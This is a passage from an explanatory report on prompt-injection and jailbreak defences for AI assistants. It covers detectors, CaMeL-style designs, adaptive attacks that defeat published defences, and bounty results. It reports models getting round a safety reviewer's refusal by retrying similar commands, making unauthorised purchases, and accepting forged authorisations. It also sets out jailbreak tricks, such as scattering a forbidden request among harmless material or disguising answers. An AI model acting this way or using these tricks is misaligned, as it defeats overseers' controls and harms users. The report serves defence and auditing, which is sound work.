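Developers can also train the model to prioritize instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposes training models to follow the higher-ranked source whenever two instructions conflict. It compares a model without this training to an operating system that runs every program with full administrative powers.

Developers now do this deliberately, and *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary training data reinforces the habit, because the conversations in it nearly always show a model obeying its system prompt. The ranking makes security depend on correct labels, since a model trained to trust text labelled as coming from the system will also trust outside text that carries this label by mistake or through forgery. The retailer's engineers can mislabel text with any model, for example by pasting part of a customer's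 email into the system prompt.

Researchers are still working out how best to tell a model which inputs outrank others. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) compares special tokens at the start of each block, a tag on every token, and its own method, which adds the rank signal deeper inside the model. In its experiments, the system prompt and the user share the top rank, above outside data. This ranking addresses the fraudster's email, but not a customer who talks the assistant out of its refund limit.

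### Detecting attacks

A detector is a separate classifier that reads the model's input or output and blocks whatever looks like an attack. It requires no change to the model, so the retailer could put one in front of a rented assistant within days. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) accept that detectors make attacks harder, since the attacker has to deceive two systems. But they point out that a detector's output is still an educated guess, so it can't guarantee that it will block an attack.

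Some newer detectors look for the effects of an attack instead of its wording. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key to repeat and tells it to ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise. If the assistant attempts the same action in both runs, the incoming text must have prompted it, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

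### What happened when attackers adapted

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested such defences against adaptive attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose twelve published defences, two aimed mainly at jailbreaks and most of the rest at prompt injection. The developers of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates close to zero. The team attacked the defences with automated methods that revised each attempt based on the previous one, and held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

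Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, had attack success rates as low as 1% on a standard set of fixed attacks against agents. Adaptive attacks against either defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. They also raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, from 2% to 96%. Of the four detectors tested, three, including Google's Model Armor, let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the best let through 71%. MELON failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95% of the time against one who knew about it. Attackers bypassed Data Sentinel in every case.

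These rates show that a determined attacker can beat each defence, but they don't predict how often a fraudster would. Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit computing power, and their automated attacks on detectors received the detector's confidence score after every attempt. The retailer's fraudster would learn, at most, whether any stolen data arrived. However, the people in the competition had only limited information and feedback, and collectively they still succeeded in every scenario. The automated search had a 69% success rate on a subset of those scenarios.

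It is also not entirely clear which version of spotlighting failed. Nasr and colleagues describe it as putting delimiters around trusted text, but Hines and colleagues mark the untrusted text and advise against relying on delimiters. The result is therefore weaker evidence about datamarking and encoding.

A near-zero attack success rate on a public set of attacks proves very little about a defence, because developers often build the defence around the same kinds of attack that they later use to test it. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-perfect scores on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

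Layers also help less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If a detector misses 10% of attacks and the model obeys 2%, only 0.2% get through if texts that fool the detector are no more likely than others to fool the model. The adaptive attacks got past the detector and the model together, even when the team combined several guardrails. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as one layer, because they are easy to install and stop careless or opportunistic attacks. Most attacks on a mid-sized retailer may well be of that kind.

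### Limiting privileges and requiring approval

Restricting permissions works whether or not anyone recognises the attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a simple version for agents: the model commits in advance to the tools it needs for a task, and ordinary software disables the rest. If an employee asks only for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant has no tool for sending mail, so hidden text telling it to forward order records can at worst spoil the summary.

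This works less well when a legitimate task requires the same tools as the attack. An employee who asks the assistant to answer the complaints has to let it look up orders and send email, and the fraudster needs only those two tools. The retailer can restrict the tools themselves, for instance by limiting each lookup to orders placed by the person who wrote in, but its engineers then have to design for a particular task and know it well.

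Human approval requires a person to confirm an action before the model carries it out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that this slows the work and that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. An employee who confirms 200 routine refunds a day is unlikely to notice a fraudulent one. Approval is more useful when reserved for a few serious actions, such as sending customer data outside the company.

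It also matters whether the model or ordinary code decides when to ask for approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of a written policy that tells the model when to pause for the user's approval. In simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks, 18.8% of the time without the policy and 8.0% with it. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the policy lowered the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These tasks were difficult because of ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the figures don't show how well the policy works against planted text. Since the policy is itself only an instruction to the model, an email that misleads the model might also convince it that it doesn't need approval. Ordinary code that requires confirmation for every refund above a set sum doesn't have this weakness.

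OpenAI also uses a second model as a reviewer in Codex, its programming agent. The reviewer checks certain commands that would run outside a restricted area and blocks those it considers unsafe. Unlike a human reviewer, it doesn't get tired, but the control still depends on the agent accepting its decisions. In tests that began just after a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the decision 5% of the time, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never tried to.

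### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a stricter principle, that untrusted text must be unable to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the most developed attempt to build an agent this way. It extends the dual LLM pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text instead.

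Suppose an employee asks the retailer's assistant to read the latest complaint and email the customer the status of the order. A system built like CaMeL would go through these steps:

1. The privileged model sees only the employee's request. From this it writes a short computer program, which says to fetch the latest complaint, find the order number in it, look up that order, and send its status to the email address stored with it.
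2. Ordinary software, with no language model in it, runs the program and fetches the complaint. It does not show the text to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the complaint and returns an order number. The software stores the number under a label, and the privileged model can refer to the label without seeing what it stands for.
4. The software records where each piece of data came from. In this case the order number came from a stranger's email, and the address came from the retailer's own database.
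5. Before each action, the software checks that record against rules the retailer has set. One rule might be that order details can go only to the address stored with the order. The software refuses any action that breaks a rule.

The fraudster's hidden text can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program without access to the email. The text also can't make the quarantined model send anything. Both protections hold even if the quarantined model follows the hidden text, so this kind of design can offer guarantees that a detector can't.

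The guarantees cover which actions happen, but much less of the data those actions use. Hidden text could make the quarantined model return another customer's order number. The program above would then send that customer a puzzling message about their own parcel, which would be a nuisance. If the program instead replied to whoever sent the complaint, the fraudster would receive the other customer's order details, unless the retailer had written a rule that compares the sender with the order. Much of the security therefore depends on the quality of the rules the retailer has to write.

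Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks an assistant to email the day's schedule to a manager. An injection in the calendar can't redirect the email, but it can change the email's content. The design also doesn't protect against attacks in the user's own request, such as text the user pasted from a malicious website.

The design also makes the agent less flexible. An employee might tell the assistant to follow whatever instructions are in a supplier's email, but the design is meant to prevent an email from determining the assistant's next step. The same limit would stop the agent in Christodorescu and colleagues' example from following one fault report to another.

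### What each design pattern gives up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six design patterns, including the dual LLM pattern and "code-then-execute", the approach behind CaMeL. Each improves security by limiting what the agent can do.

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an attacker may still manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Using anything it finds to decide or to write a reply | A user can still steer the choice among the permitted actions |
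| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Changing the plan in light of what it reads | Altering the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Passing on detail, or judging documents side by side | Getting the attacker's own document wrongly classified |
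| Dual LLM | One model plans and acts, and another reads outside text | Letting the planner see the material it is handling | Corrupting the values that the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program, which then runs on outside data | Taking steps that the program doesn't contain | Altering the values inside the program's steps |
| Context minimisation | The software turns the user's message into a query, then deletes the message before the model replies | Replies that reflect the details of what the user wrote | Influencing the original query |

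The paper applies the patterns to ten kinds of application. For a customer-service chatbot, it suggests the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns. Such a chatbot might send a link to the customer's last order or to the page for changing a password. It would be very hard to attack, but it would work more like a menu than the assistant the retailer wanted, because it couldn't judge whether a late parcel deserved a refund. For a programming agent, which must read and act on a lot of outside text, only the dual LLM pattern applies.

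The retailer can use different patterns for different tasks. It could let a model without tools summarise incoming mail, use a fixed list of actions for account questions, and send refund decisions to an employee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model, but few businesses need general-purpose customer-service software.

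These designs are also easier to audit, because an assessor can read the code to check whether the planning model ever receives outside text. The answer does not change when the supplier updates the model, whereas a success rate can.

### Success rates in 2026

Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the reports they release with new models. In the table below, the Claude figures come from VentureBeat's account of the February card and its comparison of the May card with a competitor's. The GPT figures come from OpenAI.

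| Model | What testers attacked | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding agent | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a graphical desktop | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a graphical desktop | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a graphical desktop | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Browser agent | Average per attempt | Off | 31.5% |
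| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent | Average per attempt | On | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's set of 1,810 attacks on agents | 15 per scenario | Not stated | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Gray Swan's set of 1,810 attacks on agents | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Average per query | Not stated | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% |

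Within each test, newer models and active safeguards do better. OpenAI attributes Astra's gains to training against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that keeps looking for new weaknesses. This is closer to the only kind of adversarial training that Nasr and colleagues consider effective, in which the attacks improve as the model learns.

The rows can't be ranked against each other. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack as a coding agent but failed against most as a desktop agent, so a single rate for the model would be meaningless. The effects of safeguards, which appear decisive for Opus 4.8 and modest for Opus 4.6, can't be compared directly because one pair of figures is an average per attempt and the other counts any success within 200 attempts. VentureBeat also points out that OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 covers only tests of connections to other software, using attacks that were already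 known.

OpenAI's two measurements for Astra each have a weakness. The company used GPT-Red both to train the model and to test it, and a model may do better against an attacker it was trained against. The 8.5% figure from Gray Swan, an outside testing company, comes from a fixed set of 1,810 attacks, the kind of test Nasr and colleagues warn about. The attacks came from competitions held by April, months before Astra's release, and none were written for Astra, so an attacker who adapted to it would probably do better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that the per-query rates are not the probability of a breach in real use, which also depends on what the agent can reach and how often anyone attacks it.

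Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection. It also says the underlying model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. That finding concerns the model's general behaviour, but invented permissions worked best in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, so the model could score well on the benchmark and still have a weakness that matters for an email assistant.

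All these figures go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the card for Fable 5.1's successor on 11 November.

### What repetition does to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In Christodorescu and colleagues' example, a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 63% over 100 attempts. Over the same number of attempts, the chance would be about 98% at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77% and about 19% at Astra's rate of 0.21%. If the retailer received 50 hostile emails a month, and they were as effective as OpenAI's test attacks, it could expect one success roughly every nine or ten months at Astra's rate. Astra's lower rate is a real improvement, but attacks would still succeed often enough to justify limiting what one success can do.

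Treating attempts as independent is a simplification, as the results for Opus 4.6 show. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time within 25 attempts and almost certainly within 200. The reported success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, most likely because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others and repeated attempts on those keep failing.

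An average success rate doesn't show how successful attacks are spread across scenarios. Suppose the average is 1% across 100 scenarios. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success in every scenario, attacks will have succeeded in about 63 scenarios after 100 attempts on each. If attacks always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 99, the average is still 1%, but only that one scenario is affected. The retailer could fix it, for example by removing the tool involved, but would need a different remedy for a weakness spread evenly over everything the assistant does.

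The calculation can also understate the danger, because attackers learn from their failures. An attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that falls for it, as Anthropic notes in its card. If each agent independently had a 1% chance of obeying the email, about ten would obey. If they all run the same model and respond alike, there might instead be a 99% chance that none obeys and a 1% chance that all thousand do. The expected number of victims is ten in both cases, but an insurer or a regulator would worry much more about the second.

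### What an auditor should ask for

A supplier that quotes an attack success rate should be able to say whether it is an average over attempts or the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. The auditor should also ask for results at several attempt limits, such as 1, 10 and 100. A breakdown by scenario is more useful than an average because it shows whether failures cluster around one tool or task. The tested configuration has to match what the company is buying, including the model version, the kind of agent and the safeguards switched on.

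The auditor should ask how long the attackers had to adapt, as well as how skilled they were and what they knew. A 2% attack success rate from skilled people who spent a month on the retailer's own assistant is more reassuring than a rate of zero from a public list of old attacks. The supplier should also report how the defence affects legitimate work, because the retailer will soon switch off a detector that delays one genuine email in twenty.

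An auditor can test permissions, approvals and designs like CaMeL without having to trick a model. A tester takes the model's place and directly attempts each forbidden action, such as a refund to a new card, a bulk export of orders or an email to an unknown address. If the surrounding software allows any of these actions, the control has failed, even if the real model rarely follows injected instructions.

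## Why does jailbreaking fall between security and safety controls, and what has been tried?

Limits on an assistant's permissions do little against jailbreaking, because the harm lies in the text the model gives the user, and the model needs no access to payment systems or databases to write it. Developers have instead trained models to refuse, put classifiers around them, banned abusive accounts and paid outsiders to find weaknesses. The best-defended models now take far more effort to jailbreak than earlier ones, but skilled testers still succeed, and protection varies greatly between models and subjects.

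### An attack without a break-in

A customer who coaxes a retailer's AI assistant into explaining how to make a poison uses their own account and the ordinary chat window. They break only a policy about what the assistant may say.

Security controls usually protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, which means keeping secrets from outsiders, preventing unauthorised changes and keeping the service running. The poison recipe isn't the retailer's secret, nobody changed the software, and the service stayed up. Researchers can stretch these terms, as Zhou and colleagues did with "behavioural integrity", but an assessor with a conventional checklist would find that every control had worked. The victims are also outside the company, so a risk assessment that counts only the company's losses will underrate the attack.

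This leaves it unclear who should deal with a jailbreak. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Someone who reports a jailbreak to a company's security team may therefore be unable to tell from its policy whether jailbreaks are in scope.

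Jailbreaking can also be hard to place in control catalogues. One from RAND, a US research organisation, recommends clear reporting paths for harmful outputs and a bug bounty for jailbreaks. This is good advice, but RAND names the threats that each control mitigates, and the threat lists it draws on have no entry for jailbreaking. It therefore lists the bounty as mitigating prompt injection, insecure output handling and several other threats.

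Responsibility is also split between the developer and the company that deploys the model. The developer trains the model and usually runs the classifiers, while the deployer writes the system prompt and knows its customers. If all those customers reach the model through the deployer's single account, the developer may detect a harmful conversation without knowing which customer was involved. The deployer could identify the customer but never hears about the conversation. Unless their contract specifies who must notify whom, neither company can act on what the other knows.

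Governments have begun to treat jailbreaks of the most capable models as a security matter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted it within days because of a jailbreak that unlocked help with cyberattacks. On 30 June, after the jailbreak had been dealt with, Anthropic announced the end of the restrictions, and it restored access worldwide the next day.

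### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev, the NIST scientist who led the agency's taxonomy of attacks, has tried to show mathematically that jailbreaks will never disappear. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) argues that no finite set of guardrails (rules, filters or classifiers that keep a model within a policy) can withstand every adversarial prompt. He adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

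Vassilev starts with an idealised system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Everything the system does is computation, so a program called a checker can stand for its guardrails. The checker receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The set of forbidden prompts is infinite. If it were finite, it would contain a longest prompt. Adding a harmless sentence to that prompt would produce a longer one that is still forbidden, which is a contradiction.
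2. Pick a number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n*", where *x* is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a search program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of that statement.
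4. This search program is short. Only the number *n* in it varies, and writing *n* down takes about log₂ *n* bits. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n*.
5. If the program ever output a prompt, a program shorter than *n* would have produced it, and the statement that the checker had accepted would be false. The search therefore never ends, and the checker can never confirm statements that are true.

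Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the argument doesn't fully support this. The truths that the checker can't confirm are about how long a program must be to generate a prompt, and a filter doesn't need to know this to block the prompt. The search also relies on the assumption that a program can list the forbidden prompts. Finally, a system that refused every message would let no forbidden prompt through, so a theorem about jailbreaks would need to require that legitimate requests get answers, and this one doesn't. The theorem is better read as an analogy between guardrails and mathematical rules than as proof that every useful system has a jailbreak.

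The paper's practical arguments are stronger. Real systems limit prompt length, and Vassilev offers a second version of the theorem for them, but the limits are so large that nobody could test every prompt that fits. Language is also ambiguous. A question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the wording alone may not show which.

Even a watertight version of the theorem would not establish how hard it is to find a successful prompt. The search could take minutes or years, and Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to do it. The theorem also would not imply that limits outside the model, such as a refund cap in the retailer's payment software, must fail. No prompt can extract knowledge that a model doesn't have, and Vassilev applies the theorems only to systems that contain the information someone wants to protect.

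When NIST announced the proof on 9 June 2026, it called for an end to "one and done" security. Its approach combines red teams that keep looking for new adversarial prompts, guardrail updates that block what they find, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. This is sound advice with or without the theorem, because testers keep finding jailbreaks. For the same reason, a record of how quickly a supplier fixes reported problems is more informative than an annual certificate. The retailer can't update the guardrails of a rented model, so it depends on its supplier for most of this work.

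### Refusal training

The most basic control is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. It needs no extra software and works well against people who ask directly, but it depends on the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

An auditor who tests only direct requests can record a nearly perfect safeguard even when a simple technique bypasses it. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the Chinese model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when they used one simple, reusable technique.

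### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's main addition to refusal training is a set of separate classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not content on acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model generated requests and answers of each kind, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques, then trained the classifiers on this data. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the output as the model produces it and can stop an answer partway through. The developer can amend the constitution and retrain the classifiers to cover new dangers.

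The researchers mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. A novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers at many steps, so a single answer is much less dangerous. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, and none of the 113 reports they submitted contained a method that worked on all ten questions.

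One report seemed to succeed only because faulty software briefly kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading rather than the classifiers, for instance with very long answers that gained points for their length. An auditor therefore has to test the software around a classifier and can't rely on an automated grader's score alone.

The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to below 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These are good results, but the human attackers had tested only the prototype, so the strongest evidence of security and the evidence of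 practicality came from different systems.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the older design, which checked inputs and outputs with separate classifiers. Attackers scattered a forbidden request among harmless material so that the input classifier missed it, or had the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier missed it. The new "exchange" classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, which makes both tricks harder.

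This classifier needed 50% more compute than the older pair, so the team added a lighter first stage that screens every conversation and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a small calculation on signals the model already produces internally as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as a high-risk flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

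| System | Test queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output pair | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

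The clearest gain is the reduction in computation. If the older pair added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the final system would add less than 1%. The drop in false refusals is modest compared with the 0.073% that the new study measured for the older pair, though it is large compared with the earlier figure of 0.38%. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less often than the final one.

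The gain in security is less certain, because the final system's score is based on a single flaw, found after 30 hours. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would have revealed about 3.7 flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The reward scheme and the questions also changed between tests. Even so, no attack got the final system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail in 1,736 hours of testing.

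A bounty can miss jailbreaks that more determined attackers find. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. The team tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions, using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. A test that records only whether the model answered will miss this drop in accuracy.

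### Bans, bounties and rapid response

Classifiers judge one conversation at a time, whereas account enforcement looks for people who repeatedly attempt jailbreaks. Most attackers fail many times before they succeed, and each failure gives the developer a chance to notice and ban them. Enforcement is weaker when a banned user can open another account, or when an attacker succeeds on the first attempt by using a jailbreak somebody else developed. Legitimate researchers also get banned unless the developer gives them permission to test.

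Bug bounties pay such researchers to report what they find. In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, backed the idea. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that they compared it to the way disclosure makes ordinary software more secure. A bounty helps only if somebody acts on the reports, and the two bodies warned that a company without the right foundations may mishandle them, according to a summary in Professional Security.

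The system for reporting jailbreaks was still patchy a year later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) adds that universal jailbreaks call for coordination between companies, whereas most disclosure programmes handle bugs in one vendor's product.

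The effects of slow responses were visible in May 2026, when the research non-profit FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese model. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked on the new one without changes. Low-skill attackers got past its safeguards in 98–100% of cases in every subject tested.

Companies that receive many reports also have to decide which problems to fix first. For ordinary software flaws, they often use a standard severity score called CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a similar system for jailbreaks. The system would grade a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's capabilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A jailbreak that makes the retailer's assistant swear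 would then rank far below one that unlocks weapons advice, though both break a content policy.

The retailer's assistant has no reason to discuss chemistry, so the retailer can use a filter to block everything except requests about orders, deliveries and returns, and few genuine customers will notice. The developer can't do this because a general-purpose assistant has to distinguish chemistry students from poisoners.

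### How much effort does a jailbreak take?

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so the time needed to find a jailbreak is a better measure of a safeguard than whether one exists. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. Using a publicly known weakness, an expert needed about 10 minutes to get the first to answer questions on biological misuse. The second required more than 7 hours and a new attack, roughly 40 times the effort.

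The protection is uneven across subjects. The summary of AISI researcher Xander Davies in *State of Jailbreaks* gives figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack, so more capable models aren't automatically safer. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort companies put into building and testing them.

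*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) measures the effort of jailbreaking a model in dollars. FAR.AI built a tool that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It then estimated what an attacker with the same tool would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all subjects and $24 for cyberattacks alone, and the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

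That figure describes one method of attack. According to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, AISI's testers had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to its launch, some within hours. The testers had extensive access and some inside knowledge of the system, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't have. OpenAI may also have fixed what they found before FAR.AI ran its test. Still, a well-informed expert may need only a few hours to beat a safeguard that is expensive to beat with an automated search of known techniques.

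Automated jailbreaking is also improving. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A red-team study by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), ran automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests, and the models resisted most of them. An earlier version, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), found that fixed disguises hardly worked any more and that most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies, much as they do against prompt injection defences.

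The newest results, from November 2026, are in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds. For help with chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, Neon's figure is 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success on chemical weapons after about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon. A single success is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these rates can't be compared with AISI's figures in hours or FAR.AI's in dollars.

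### Is effort a better measure for an audit?

Every system AISI has tested would fail if passing meant that nobody could jailbreak it, so a buyer would learn nothing from the result. Measuring the effort needed to jailbreak a model would separate the $58 model from the $14,000 one, and it fits NIST's aim of making attacks unaffordable. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, shows how a hypothetical developer could estimate the effort needed to evade its safeguards and use the estimate to model how much the assistant would help people do harm. AISI presents this as one way to connect test results to deployment decisions. The answer would still depend on guesses about how many people would try and how long they would persist.

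However, an effort figure is easy to misread. It depends on the attackers' skill, tools and access, and often on the luck of a few people. FAR.AI reports that for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. An effort figure also covers only the subjects tested, so 7 hours for biology doesn't show how long a jailbreak for fraud would take. It measures only the first attacker's work. Once someone publishes the method, others need only copy it, as the DeepSeek case shows.

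Measuring only the effort needed to jailbreak a model also rewards excessive caution. Anthropic's prototype was very hard to jailbreak partly because it refused so much, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. An audit therefore needs to measure false refusals as well as effort. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) combines the two in an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests, including under common attacks, while still answering harmless ones.

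Pass or fail remains the right test for known attacks. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its leaderboard, lists attacks that a leading model should withstand because other developers already defend against them. Failing shows that a model's developer left out available protection, though a model that passes isn't necessarily secure. A buyer could reasonably require a supplier to block every published jailbreak on such a list, report how much effort new ones took, and fix reported ones within an agreed time. These requirements can go into a contract, and an assessor can check whether the supplier meets them.

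### Models that anyone can download

Most of these controls work only while the developer runs the model. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The user of a downloaded copy can switch off the classifiers and decline updates, and has no account for the developer to ban. The downloaded parameters retain the refusal training, but AISI reports that basic techniques remove it cheaply. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

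Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might help, since a downloaded model can't output information it never learned. AISI describes early evidence that this can prevent harmful capabilities while preserving useful ones, but says it is unclear how precise and effective the method can be in practice. Someone with the model's parameters could try to train it on the missing material.

A retailer that runs a downloaded model takes over the developer's role. It can put its own classifiers around its copy, ban abusive customers and install fixes, and an auditor can check all of this. These controls protect the retailer's chat service, but someone determined to poison a person can download the same model and run it at home without them.

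Strong safeguards on closed models therefore mostly delay access to dangerous capabilities. AISI's trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. AISI argues that governments and companies can use such a delay to strengthen other defences before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

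## Why is model extraction hard to control, and what has been proposed?

Model extraction can shorten the delay that safeguards on closed models provide, because a developer can copy a leading model's abilities without copying its safeguards. Extraction is also hard to recognise because the provider permits every query, and every answer is the product it sells. A few controls prevent particular kinds of copying by withholding something from all customers. Most others only slow copying or reveal it once it is under way, and some of the burden falls on honest users.

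### What the attacker takes

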